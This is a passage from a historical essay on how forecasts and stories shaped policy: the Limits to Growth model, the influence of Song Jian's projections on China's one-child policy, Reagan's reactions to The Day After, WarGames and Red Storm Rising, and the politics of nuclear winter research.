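*The Limits to Growth* appeared in the same month as Rockefeller's report. The Club of Rome, a private group of industrialists, scientists and officials, had commissioned it from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote the book, which was based on a computer model called World3.

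World3 treats the world as a single unit and tracks five main quantities: population, industrial capital, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. It starts in 1900 and moves forward in small steps. At each step the computer adds births to the population and subtracts deaths, then adds new investment to the stock of machinery and subtracts what has worn out. The rates depend on the other quantities. For example, the death rate goes up if food per person falls or pollution rises.

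Growth in the model leads to more growth, because more people have more children and more factories produce more of the goods needed to build factories. Shortages and pollution eventually slow it down, but only after a delay. Pollution may take decades to do its full harm, and a population with many young people keeps growing after couples start having fewer children. Population and industry can therefore grow past the level the world can sustain before anything stops them.

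The "standard run" assumes that people keep behaving much as they had since 1900, and that in 1970 the world had enough non-renewable resources for 250 years at that year's rate of use. Industry keeps growing into the twenty-first century and uses up the richest deposits. It then has to spend more and more of its capital extracting what is left, until new investment no longer replaces worn-out machinery. Industrial output collapses, and farming, which depends on industry for fertiliser and equipment, collapses too. Population peaks some years later, then falls as people die from lack of food and medical care.

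Doubling the resources assumed in the model only postponed the collapse, which then came from pollution. Limiting both births and industrial capital and adding cleaner technology produced a stable world. The Limits to Growth presented the runs as showing how the system tended to behave, without predicting exact dates. Economists objected that the model had no real place for prices. When something becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, look for more and invent substitutes. The modelers replied that such responses take time and capital, which is true, but their results depended heavily on how strong they assumed those responses to be.

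### Mansholt, Salzburg and Global 2000

Sicco Mansholt, the Dutch vice president of the European Commission, saw the MIT team's findings before *The Limits to Growth* came out. On 9 February 1972 he cited the study in a letter to the Commission's president, Franco Maria Malfatti. He wanted the member countries to stabilise their populations, consume fewer material goods per head and plan their economies centrally. He also proposed tax breaks and tariffs to favour clean, recyclable products.

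Six weeks later Malfatti resigned to stand in an Italian election, and Mansholt became president until January 1973. He was not a head of government and could do little without the member states. That spring, during a referendum campaign on enlarging the Community, the French Communist leader Georges Marchais published the letter as proof that Brussels planned to make workers poorer. Raymond Barre, another vice president, wrote a rebuttal of Mansholt's economics. The Community did not adopt Mansholt's plan to limit growth. It adopted its first environmental programme in 1973, but the Commission had been preparing one since 1971.

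In February 1974 the Club of Rome brought several leaders together in Salzburg, hosted by the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky. The guests included Prime Ministers Pierre Trudeau of Canada, Olof Palme of Sweden and Joop den Uyl of the Netherlands, and Presidents Luis Echeverría of Mexico and Léopold Senghor of Senegal. They talked informally and made no commitments for their governments. The main result was another study, on relations between rich and poor countries, which the economist Jan Tinbergen led with Dutch government support. By the time of the meeting, the Arab oil embargo had made governments worry about resources whether or not their leaders had read The Limits to Growth.

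Mexico may be an exception. The Seneca Effect's *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* (2022), by Ugo Bardi, a member of the Club of Rome, attributes Echeverría's population policy directly to Victor Urquidi, a Mexican economist and fellow member. Echeverría supported large families when he ran for president in 1970, then reversed himself. His population law, which promoted family planning, took effect in January 1974, a month before Salzburg, so the meeting cannot have caused it. Urquidi headed a college whose demographers had been studying the country's growth since the 1960s, and his advice would have made sense without World3. The law has lasted, but it is better evidence of a well-placed adviser's influence than of the book's.

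Jimmy Carter came closest to commissioning his own version of *The Limits to Growth*. In May 1977 he ordered a study of how the world's population, resources and environment would probably change by 2000. His order did not mention the book, and the oil crisis had given presidents other reasons to want such a forecast. But the staff compared the government's forecasting models with the book's model, World3. *The Global 2000 Report to the President* came out in July 1980 and warned of a more crowded and polluted world. Officials responded with a list of proposals, but Carter had lost the election by the time they published it, and Ronald Reagan's administration dropped the project.

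### Song Jian and the one-child policy

People have blamed *The Limits to Growth* for China's one-child policy, one of the harshest social policies of the century. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh made the scholarly case, arguing that the policy's core ideas came from Western science, especially the Club of Rome's work (Greenhalgh 2003). Her *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005) follows those ideas through one man, Song Jian.

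Song was a Soviet-trained missile scientist. His patron was Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser, according to UC Irvine School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). In 1975 Song visited Twente University of Technology in the Netherlands, where a young mathematician, Geert Jan Olsder, showed him around. Olsder told Waning, in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, that he and Song ran out of things to say and went for a beer. Olsder then brought up his group's work on population, which the Club of Rome had inspired, and Song was interested at once.

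The group had imagined an island with no migration and too many old people, and asked how quickly it could reach a better mix of ages. Olsder and Strijbos, in *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, treat this as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. In standard notation, the model is

∂p/∂t + ∂p/∂a = −m(a)p, with p(0, t) = u(t)

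where p(a, t) is the number of people of age a at time t, m(a) is the death rate at that age and u(t) is the number of births per year. According to the equation, everyone gets older and some die, while newborns enter at age zero. The planner can change only u, and has to choose it so that the population reaches the desired mix as soon as possible. An engineer who guided missiles would have recognised the problem. The equation has no term for what parents want, or for what officials would have to do to them to change u.

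Greenhalgh says that Song absorbed more of the Club of Rome's thinking in Helsinki in 1978, at a world congress on automatic control. Back in China, he ran population projections on the defence industry's computers. Liang Zhongtang, who opposed the one-child limit, met Song at a conference in Chengdu in 1979. Liang told Marketplace (2010) that Song could calculate a hundred years of population in an hour, when hardly anyone else had a computer. Song's group calculated that at three children per woman China would have 4.26 billion people by 2080. They put the ideal population at 700 million or less, which meant close to one child per woman. In Greenhalgh's account, these figures persuaded the leadership that it had no alternative.

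Bardi disputes the Helsinki part. The proceedings list 294 papers, none of them by a Club of Rome member, and Bardi could not find Song's name. Bardi also says the only Western text Greenhalgh can show Song citing is *Blueprint for Survival*, a British manifesto of 1972 that did not come from the Club. This is a fair objection to the idea that Song brought World3 to China, since his projections tracked the population by age and did not include resources or industry. But the Dutch link doesn't depend on Greenhalgh alone, because Olsder remembers meeting Song at the Helsinki congress and hearing him talk about the population paper in later years.

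China was limiting births long before Song's projections. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) shows that in the 1970s, under Mao, the state made couples marry late, wait at least four years between births and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Officials tracked women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. Fertility fell from nearly six children per woman around 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 at the end of the decade.

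Party leaders were already considering a one-child limit in 1978, according to Whyte, Wang and Cai. They wanted income per person to rise as fast as possible, and fewer births would help raise it. Free Malaysia Today's *The end of China's one-child policy, 10 years later* (2026) says Vice Premier Chen Muhua proposed the limit in 1979 with the backing of Deng Xiaoping, who was also a vice premier but held more power than the premier, Hua Guofeng. Several provinces began restricting couples to one child late that year, according to *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals*. Song's group published its projections early in 1980, and the leadership announced the policy nationally in an open letter that September.

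Whyte, Wang and Cai accept that *The Limits to Growth* and similar books influenced Song. They think his group gave the leaders a scientific-sounding reason for a policy they already wanted, so the leaders' use of this work would be largely symbolic. But White (2016), in *China's Population Policy in Historical Context*, writes that the scientists persuaded Deng the policy was absolutely necessary. Olsder believes China would have adopted the policy anyway, perhaps in a different form or at a different time, though he has an obvious reason to hope so.

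The timing supports Whyte, Wang and Cai's account of where the policy came from, but Greenhalgh is probably right that Song made it stricter. Liang and others were arguing for two children, spaced well apart, and some senior leaders had doubts about a one-child limit. A computer projection that seemed to prove that only a one-child limit would work made the two-child plan harder to defend. The popular book influenced the policy only indirectly. None of these accounts describes Deng or Hua reading it, and Song relied on a technical paper that the book had helped to inspire.

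Even a small push towards the one-child policy could have done enormous harm. In 1983, the worst year, China carried out 14.4 million abortions, 20.7 million sterilisations and 17.8 million insertions of contraceptive coils, many of them forced. The government relaxed the limit for many rural families from 1984 but kept a version of it until the end of 2015. Whyte, Wang and Cai conclude that a two-child policy could have brought fertility down further with far less suffering. They reject the official claim that the one-child policy prevented 400 million births, because most of the fall in fertility came before the policy and economic growth would have caused much of the rest.

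The warning became dangerous in China because few people could check it and the state could force people to comply. Economists publicly attacked *The Limits to Growth* within weeks of its publication, and Nixon's commission had to persuade a president and Congress. Song's critics had no computers of their own and faced a scientist the leadership trusted. World3 and the island model projected the effects of fewer births, but neither could establish whether or how a government should reduce them.

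Because the policy did so much harm, the Club of Rome's defenders deny that the book influenced it, while opponents of environmentalism repeat the claim that it did, sometimes with details that Greenhalgh's evidence doesn't support. Denials from defenders such as Bardi therefore deserve as much caution as a publisher's claims about its book's influence.

### How the forecasts fared

Ehrlich's central forecast was wrong. Famines killed several million people in the 1970s and 1980s, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere, but not hundreds of millions. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, to over eight billion, and food production has grown faster. The forecast's failure can't be explained by people heeding the book, because farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the high-yielding wheat and rice that did most to prevent famine before it came out. The world's population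 growth rate had also peaked in the 1960s. Ehrlich was right that growth could not continue at that rate, but mostly wrong about how it would end. He later said the book had been too optimistic.

Song's projection of 4.26 billion was unrealistic even in 1980, because it assumed three children per woman when the fertility rate had already fallen below that. China's population peaked at about 1.4 billion and began to shrink in 2022. The government now encourages births, with little success.

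*Global 2000* was much more accurate. It projected 6.35 billion people in 2000, and the actual population was about 6.1 billion. Population is easier to forecast twenty years ahead than a hundred, because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born.

The forecasts in *The Limits to Growth* are harder to judge. The book included a table showing how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing and nobody found any more. The table gave dates before 2000 for oil and several metals, which critics often cite as failed predictions. The standard run put the collapse in the twenty-first century. In 2008 the Australian researcher Graham Turner compared that run with thirty years of data and found a good match. This was a weak test, because the standard run looks much like continued growth until the turning point. Industrial output per person then peaks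 early in this century and drops steeply, which has not happened. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington found that recent data fitted two other runs better, one with twice the resources and one with much faster technical progress. Growth slows in both, but only the first ends in collapse.

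## Reagan and stories of nuclear war, 1982–1987

Ronald Reagan, whose administration dropped *Global 2000*, took more interest in stories than in forecasts. A former film actor, he liked to retell plots in meetings, and he kept a diary throughout his presidency, so historians know unusually well when he came across several stories about nuclear war and, in one case, what he thought that same day. The best-documented cases are two films, *The Day After* and *WarGames*, which are useful to compare with the books.

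### From the arms build-up to the 1987 treaty

When Reagan took office in 1981, he believed the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in military strength. He ordered a new land-based nuclear missile, revived the B-1 bomber, and went ahead with a NATO plan from Jimmy Carter's time to station Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. Yet in December 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles, according to Far Out's *The TV movie that changed the course of the Cold War*.

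Reagan proposed the basic bargain in November 1981, before any of the stories that supposedly inspired it had appeared. He offered to cancel the Pershings if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. Many people thought he expected the Soviet government to refuse, and it did.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1981 | Reagan offers to cancel the Pershings in exchange for the Soviet missiles |
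| March 1983 | He announces the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned shield against missiles |
| June 1983 | He watches *WarGames* |
| October 1983 | He watches *The Day After* |
| November 1983 | The first Pershings reach West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walk out |
| January 1984 | Reagan gives a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union |
| June 1984 | He lists *The Third World War* among the books he is reading |
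| March 1985 | Gorbachev comes to power |
| January 1986 | Gorbachev proposes abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000 |
| October 1986 | Reagan, who has read *Red Storm Rising*, meets Gorbachev at Reykjavik |
| December 1987 | They sign the INF Treaty |

### The Fate of the Earth and the nuclear freeze

In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American journalist Jonathan Schell argued that a large nuclear war might kill everyone. He thought the uncertainty made no moral difference, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born, and people had no right to risk that, however small the chance.

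There is no record that Reagan read Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). If it affected him, it was through the nuclear freeze movement, which wanted both superpowers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Schell gave the movement arguments and publicity, but campaigners had been promoting a freeze since 1980, and officials' careless remarks about surviving a nuclear war had also frightened people. In June 1982 up to a million protesters gathered in New York.

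Reagan told reporters on 31 March 1982 that a freeze would have to wait until the United States had caught up. *The Good Guys Win* (Griffin 2018), a dissertation on Reagan's use of fiction, recounts that he also said he wanted to cut nuclear weapons dramatically and that "everybody would be a loser" in a nuclear war. The House of Representatives passed a diluted freeze resolution with no legal force in 1983, and Reagan won 49 states the next year. The protests probably made him more careful to talk about peace, but no one knows how much of that was due to Schell.

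### The Day After

*The Day After*, a television film directed by Nicholas Meyer, shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and the survivors' slow deaths from radiation. About 100 million people watched it on ABC on 20 November 1983. Reagan had watched it at Camp David on the morning of 10 October and wrote that day that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed" (Reagan, 1983, *Diary Entry*).

Retellings usually leave out the rest of the entry, in which Reagan responded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". That was already his policy. In November he dismissed the film in his diary as "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that the administration would "take over" its message. The White House asked ABC to put the secretary of state, George Shultz, on the air immediately after the broadcast. A staff folder released by the Reagan Library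 (2022) includes a Los Angeles Times column arguing that nothing mattered compared with ending the nuclear threat, which was not the lesson the White House wanted viewers to draw. Gizmodo concludes from the two diary entries that the film confirmed what Reagan already thought, and it is hard to read them any other way.

The most quoted evidence for the film's influence is a telegram that Reagan supposedly sent Meyer after his negotiations with Gorbachev, saying the film had played a part. Meyer said in a 2010 interview that the telegram was a myth and that the words came from a friend's letter. He has continued to claim that the film influenced Reagan. In an interview quoted in JoBlo's *Did 1983’s The Day After prevent a nuclear war?*, Meyer said the film sent Reagan "into such a tailspin" that he signed the only treaty that ever led to the dismantling of nuclear weapons. In fact, a 1991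 treaty removed thousands more. Directors are about as reliable on the influence of their films as authors and publishers are on the influence of their books.

Others have embellished the story further. In August 2026, one of the people behind a new film about Reykjavik wrote in Jewish World Review that Reagan changed his mind about whether nuclear war was winnable after watching *The Day After*. But Reagan had told reporters eighteen months before seeing *The Day After* that everybody would lose such a war.

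The political scientist Beth Fischer argued in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan turned towards negotiation by January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, after several shocks the previous autumn, including the film *The Day After*. In his speech that month, Reagan imagined a Soviet couple and an American couple sheltering from the rain and finding they had much in common. The Nation's *It's Time to Face Up to Our Nuclear Reality* calls the film a turning point, because soon after seeing it Reagan spoke of his dream that nuclear weapons would be "banished from the face of the Earth".

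The timing is consistent with the film having influenced Reagan, but he had already announced SDI in March 1983, hoping it would make nuclear weapons obsolete. For this reason, Griffin thinks many histories "greatly overstate" the film's importance. His doubts carry more weight because his dissertation argues that fiction shaped Reagan's policies, which gave him good reason to credit the film.

Reagan was also hearing about nuclear war from the Pentagon. In 1982 officials briefed him on the American war plan and involved him in an exercise. According to the briefing outline described in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, a massive attack could kill 80 million Americans without civil defence. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that another briefing, in the autumn of 1983, resembled *The Day After* in several ways. The film may have helped him picture what the generals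 were describing, but its effect can't be separated from the effect of the briefings.

### WarGames

In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer, mistakes it for a game, and almost starts a nuclear war. Reagan saw the film on its opening weekend. On 8 June 1983, according to MEL Magazine, he described the plot at length to a White House meeting of officials and members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?"

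According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, Vessey came back a week later and told Reagan that the problem was "much worse than you think". Memos, working groups and studies followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive titled National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security.

This is a clear agenda effect. Reagan asked a question because of a film, an official had to answer it, and the answer led the bureaucracy to act. The main weakness in this account is that most retellings depend on Kaplan, who published in 2016, and the directive does not mention *WarGames*. The government also had other reasons to act. Computer scientists had been warning about break-ins since the 1960s, and one of them, Willis Ware, had advised the film's writers. In the summer of 1983, young hackers from Milwaukee got into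 dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The government would surely have written a computer security policy eventually, but Reagan's question probably brought it forward.

The policy only partly lasted. NSDD-145 gave the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, a large role in protecting civilian government computers. Congress objected and passed a law in 1987 that gave much of this work to a civilian agency. George H. W. Bush replaced the directive in 1990.

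It helped that Reagan had asked a narrow question that Vessey could answer within a week. It also helped that hardly anyone in the room had an opinion about computer security yet, whereas everyone around Reagan had held firm opinions about nuclear weapons for years.

### Hackett and Clancy

*The Third World War: August 1985* (1978), by the retired British general Sir John Hackett, describes a Soviet invasion of West Germany. The war ends after the Soviets destroy Birmingham with a nuclear missile, NATO destroys Minsk in return, and the Soviet government collapses. The book sold three million copies. In an essay for War Room, the historian Adam Seipp explains that Hackett originally had NATO lose West Germany and take two years to fight its way back. Serving and recently retired NATO officers who worried about morale persuaded him to write a quicker victory. An American general, William DePuy,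 supplied dozens of pages on how the US Army would fight. The novel was therefore partly an argument for military reforms that these officers wanted.

Seipp writes that at least two American presidents read Hackett's book, and that Reagan talked about its influence on his thinking. Griffin, however, found only that Reagan listed it among his current reading in June 1984, and found no later public mention of it. Reagan's arms build-up was by then in its fourth year, so the book cannot have prompted it unless he had read it much earlier. Carter had also already begun some of the weapons programmes.

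Tom Clancy's *Red Storm Rising* came out in August 1986. In the novel, terrorists cripple a Soviet oil refinery, and the Soviet leaders decide to break NATO and then seize oil in the Middle East. They invade West Germany and capture Iceland. NATO wins with stealth aircraft, better tanks and excellent intelligence, and neither side uses nuclear weapons. When Reagan met Clancy in March 1985, he asked who would win, and Clancy told him, "The good guys."

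That October Reagan flew to Reykjavik, Iceland, to meet Gorbachev. He told his staff that the novel was his "research" for the summit, and they assumed he was joking about the setting. Over two days the leaders came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to the laboratory during those ten years and Reagan refused.

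Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was horrified because she thought Western Europe needed nuclear weapons to deter the larger Soviet armies. She telephoned Reagan on 13 October, the day after the summit. Her adviser Charles Powell listened in and wrote two notes. The more secret one, published in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Selections from MT's files as Prime Minister, 1986-88*, records that Reagan "strongly commended" *Red Storm Rising* to her as "an excellent picture of the Soviet Union's intentions and strategy". Powell later told Griffin that Thatcher's circle had feared other readers would think Reagan's grasp of strategy was limited.

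After the British government released the note at the end of 2015, the story soon changed in the retelling. On American public radio, Smith (2015) reported that Reagan had recommended the book before the summit. Powell's note shows that the novel impressed Reagan, but not that he offered Gorbachev anything because of the book.

Griffin makes the best case that a novel influenced Reagan's thinking about nuclear weapons. Reagan had long believed that the West could give them up only if it could stop a Soviet invasion without them. Nearly all his advisers thought it couldn't. In December 1986 the Joint Chiefs told him that closing the gap in conventional forces would take at least a decade and tens of billions of dollars. Reagan was far more confident than they were, and Griffin thinks he got much of that confidence from the novel, in which NATO wins a conventional war with weapons it already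 had or was about to get.

The argument is ingenious, but Reagan could have got the same confidence from officials. In 1984 Vessey had told him about America's lead in high technology, and by 1985 the Joint Chiefs had concluded that the armed forces were much readier for combat than in 1980. Also, according to Powell's note, Reagan praised the novel for its picture of the Soviets, not of NATO's chances. As the Margaret Thatcher Foundation points out, the Soviet leader in the novel is a supposed reformer who makes generous peace proposals to divide the West before attacking it. A president who thought this showed real Soviet intentions should have been less willing to make a deal with Gorbachev.

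Reagan had also been interested in abolishing nuclear weapons before *Red Storm Rising* came out in August 1986. When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to eliminate them all by 2000, many American officials called the proposal propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2016).

The offer at Reykjavik did not become policy. By the end of October the administration had officially settled on eliminating only ballistic missiles, and it seems to have changed the record to match. In the American account of the call with Thatcher, which the White House redid a week later, Reagan describes a plan to abolish ballistic missiles, while in Powell's notes he describes a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons.

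### Why Reagan signed the INF Treaty

Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for decades. In December 1945 he planned to take part in an anti-nuclear rally, but his studio, Warner Bros., stopped him. In 1968 he compared mutual deterrence to two men in a western saloon permanently aiming guns at each other's heads. The historian Paul Lettow wrote a book about Reagan's wish to abolish nuclear weapons. *The Power of Wishful Thinking*, in The New York Sun, calls that wish a "hidden agenda" that alarmed some of his aides. These views explain why Reagan wanted a treaty, but he held them throughout the arms build-up, so they don't explain why he got one in 1987.

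The war scare of 1983 better explains the timing of Reagan's change in tone. That year Soviet intelligence officers were looking for signs of an American first strike, and in November NATO rehearsed the move to nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer. Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. Lewis (2026), in *Unfriendly Exchange*, suspects that the scare was real, but only on the Soviet side, and says that Americans dismissed the warnings as propaganda at the time. Lewis thinks that if Reagan was worried about nuclear war that autumn, it was because of *The Day After*.

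That probably gives the film too much credit. Two days before the broadcast, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets seemed paranoid about an attack and that someone ought to tell them nobody was planning one. In June 1984, after seeing more intelligence, he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us" and that he wanted to discuss this with them in person (National Security Archive, 2013).

Reagan had no lasting Soviet partner for arms talks until Gorbachev took over, because three Soviet leaders had died in less than two and a half years. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, and the Chernobyl disaster reminded him what radiation did. He later mentioned nuclear winter among his reasons for seeking arms reductions. In February 1987 he removed the main obstacle to a deal on intermediate-range missiles when he stopped insisting that it wait for limits on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative.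 The historian Melvyn Leffler considers Gorbachev's part decisive, while Hal Brands gives more credit to Reagan for combining military pressure with a willingness to talk.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty depended on both men, but Gorbachev conceded more. Reagan signed something close to his own 1981 offer, while Gorbachev accepted terms his predecessors had rejected and gave up more than twice as many missiles. Western protesters may have helped by making European governments keen on a deal. Reagan would very probably have signed even if he had never seen *The Day After* or read a thriller. The treaty stayed in force until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it.

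### Nuclear War: A Scenario

Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024) describes, minute by minute, how a North Korean missile launched at Washington could lead to a war that ends civilisation in 72 minutes. Kirkus Reviews treats it as an update of *The Fate of the Earth*. The book has reached people in government, since both the CIA and the US Air Force's Air University have published reviews of it. Its publisher, Penguin, quotes a magazine that called it "a must-read for every world leader", but no head of government has reported acting on it.

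Jacobsen hopes that frightening readers will help. In *Annie Jacobsen on Nuclear War, Intelligence Operations, and Conspiracy Realities* (Cowen, 2025), she said that disarmament makes everyone safer. Cowen, an economist, doubted this because a country that gives up too many weapons may lose the ability to strike back, which could tempt an enemy to attack first. When he suggested spending 5% of national income on missile defence instead, Jacobsen replied that the only solution she had seen was the one Reagan found. She said Reagan watched *The Day After*, became depressed, and as a result reached out to Gorbachev. But Gorbachev did not come to power until seventeen months after Reagan saw the film.

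## Nuclear winter in Washington, Moscow and other capitals

Mikhail Gorbachev conceded more than Reagan to get the 1987 missile treaty, and in later interviews he gave some of the credit to the theory of nuclear winter. Under this theory, smoke from a nuclear war would darken the sky and ruin harvests even in countries that no bomb had hit. Its best-known advocate was Carl Sagan, a Cornell astronomer famous for his television series *Cosmos*.

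In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan complained that some policymakers dismissed books such as *On the Beach* and *The Fate of the Earth* as alarmist. He thought calculations would be harder for them to dismiss.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

The research began in 1982, when the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks published an article on the smoke that nuclear fires would produce, subtitled "Twilight at Noon". Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan then calculated how that smoke would affect the climate. Their paper, known as TTAPS from their initials, appeared in Science on 23 December 1983. The theory has five steps:

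1. Bombs that explode above cities set fire to buildings, fuel and plastics, which give off black, oily smoke.
2. Heat carries the smoke upwards. Very large fires may lift some of it into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out.
3. The soot absorbs sunlight, so the air around it warms while the ground below becomes dark and cold.
4. The warm, smoky air alters the winds, which spread the soot around the hemisphere and across the equator.
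5. Crops die from cold and lack of light, and countries that depend on imported food starve even if nobody has attacked them.

The paper's main case was a war with about 10,400 explosions totalling 5,000 megatons, the force of 5 billion tons of TNT. Sagan's team assumed that 12,000 square kilometres of city centre would burn, with 10 grams of fuel on each square centimetre, and that 1.1% of the fuel would become smoke, which makes about 13 million tonnes. They assumed that 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs would also burn, with 1.5 grams of fuel per square centimetre, and that 3.6% would become smoke, which makes another 124 million tonnes. Sagan put the threshold for severe effects at about 100 million tonnes. If 1.1% of the suburban fuel had become smoke instead of 3.6%, city centres and suburbs together would have produced about 50 million tonnes. The result therefore depended on small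 percentages that nobody had measured in a burning modern city.

For many wars of several thousand megatons, the paper found that temperatures on northern land away from the coasts could fall from a normal average of about 13°C to between −15°C and −25°C, a drop of about 28 to 38 degrees. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* misreports this as a drop of 15 to 25 degrees in average global temperature. The oceans would cool by a few degrees at most. Sagan noted that 12 to 15 degrees of cooling would be enough to wipe out American wheat and corn.

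The most surprising result was for a small war, in which 1,000 warheads with a total yield of 100 megatons burned the centres of 100 cities. Those 100 megatons were less than 1% of the yield of the world's strategic weapons, yet they produced a winter about as cold as the 5,000-megaton war did. One reason was that the team assumed 3.3% of the fuel in city centres would become smoke, three times the share it assumed for the larger war.

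The TTAPS model also treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to bring in warmth from the sea. Sagan admitted that winds might reduce the cooling by about 30%. He left this out, along with some effects that would make the winter longer.

Later models that included winds, oceans and seasons gave milder results. By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, were finding average summer cooling of a little over 10 degrees on northern land. People began to speak of "nuclear fall" or "nuclear autumn". Thompson said in a television report shown by Retro Report that nothing in the simulations made him think human extinction was a real possibility. But a summer 10 degrees colder would destroy most northern harvests. An international review by some 300 scientists had concluded in 1985 that hunger after a large war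 could kill more people than the bombs. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that much of the public remembered only that the scientists had exaggerated.

### How Sagan spread the idea

Sagan had political contacts before he worked on nuclear winter. According to Smithsonian magazine, he had helped write the passage on nuclear weapons in Jimmy Carter's farewell address. He was not a major scientific contributor to TTAPS, but the team needed his fame and protection. Three of its five members worked at a NASA research centre whose director was afraid of antagonising the Reagan administration, and Sagan persuaded him to drop his objections.

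Nearly 100 scientists examined the findings at a private meeting in April 1983. Sagan announced them on 30 October in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement with more than 10 million readers, eight weeks before the paper came out in Science. The next day he told a Washington conference that he wished he were only telling a ghost story, as Fellman recounts in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. Three weeks later, on ABC's discussion panel after *The Day After*, he compared the superpowers to two enemies with thousands of matches in a room full of petrol.

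Many scientists disliked this order of events. Sagan's defenders could reply that the findings had already gone through an unusually large review and that the subject was urgent. But he often stressed the most extreme outcomes, which made it easier for opponents to treat later, milder results as a refutation.

Sagan wrote the Foreign Affairs essay for officials. His main strategic argument was that nuclear winter made a first strike suicidal. A country that destroyed every enemy missile in its silo and suffered no retaliation might still starve because of the smoke and dust from its own attack. Sagan concluded that the two superpowers, which together had about 18,000 strategic warheads, should cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic disaster. He put that level very roughly at a few hundred explosions over cities.

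*The Cold and the Dark* (1984) was the published record of the Washington conference, according to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985). Its first author was Paul Ehrlich, who wrote *The Population Bomb*, and its second was Sagan. Ehrlich had also led a companion paper in Science, which said that human extinction could not be excluded. The book appeared after the theory had been in the news for months, and nobody has shown that Reagan or Gorbachev read it.

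Sagan testified to Congress in 1984 and 1985. Members also heard from the physicist Edward Teller, who had promoted the hydrogen bomb and was now promoting SDI, Reagan's missile shield. Pope John Paul II, who could lend moral authority to the warning, also invited Sagan to discuss nuclear winter.

### What the American government did

Some government scientists had found much the same thing before Sagan's announcement. In August 1983 a team at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, studied a war of 5,300 megatons. According to *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (2024), a National Security Archive essay reprinted by Portside, the team found that smoke could cut the light reaching the ground in the northern hemisphere by 90% or more. Land there might cool by 5 to 10 degrees on average, and by up to 30 degrees in places. They listed many uncertainties,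 including how high the smoke would rise and how long it would stay up, but thought their results broadly agreed with those of TTAPS.

The Defense Nuclear Agency, which studied the effects of nuclear weapons for the Pentagon, had prepared a briefing on nuclear winter by February 1984. One chart, in a collection edited by Burr (2024), described the expected cooling as "atmospheric trauma". Teller looked for ways to weaken the theory but also wrote that scientists had not ruled out a nuclear winter. In December a National Academy of Sciences panel agreed that severe effects were possible but stressed how little anyone knew about their size.

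*Nuclear Winter or the Effects Of a Nuclear War* (2021), the Reagan Library's guide to its papers on the subject, lists folders kept by Reagan's science adviser and by the National Security Council staff who dealt with the Soviet Union. On 11 February 1985 Reagan told an interviewer that, according to many reputable scientists, nobody would win a nuclear war because "we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". He recalled a volcanic eruption in the 1800s that had brought snow in July, and asked what a whole nuclear war would do if one volcano could do that.

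Sagan had cited the same eruption, Tambora in 1815, in Foreign Affairs. Reagan clearly knew of the theory, but newspapers had repeated the comparison often enough that he could have learned it without reading the essay. His remark doesn't show that the theory changed his mind, because he had been saying since 1982 that everybody would lose a nuclear war.

The official response came three weeks later, in a report that Congress had ordered from the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. Weinberger (1985), in *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, accepted that the effect was possible. The section on policy covered deterrence and several programmes that were already under way before Sagan's Parade article:

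| Policy in Weinberger's report | When the administration began it |
|---|---|
| New missiles, bombers and submarines | Announced October 1981 |
| Larger civil defence programme | Announced March 1982 |
| Talks on reducing strategic weapons | Opened June 1982 |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | Announced March 1983 |

Nature summed up the Pentagon's position in a headline as "yes, it may happen, but 'so what?'" At a House hearing that month, a senior defence official saw no need to re-examine nuclear strategy. Sagan complained that the Pentagon had used the study to justify its policies instead of reappraising them. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on ‘Nuclear Winter’ Study*, he said he would have given a student a D for it, or perhaps a C minus "if I was in a good mood".

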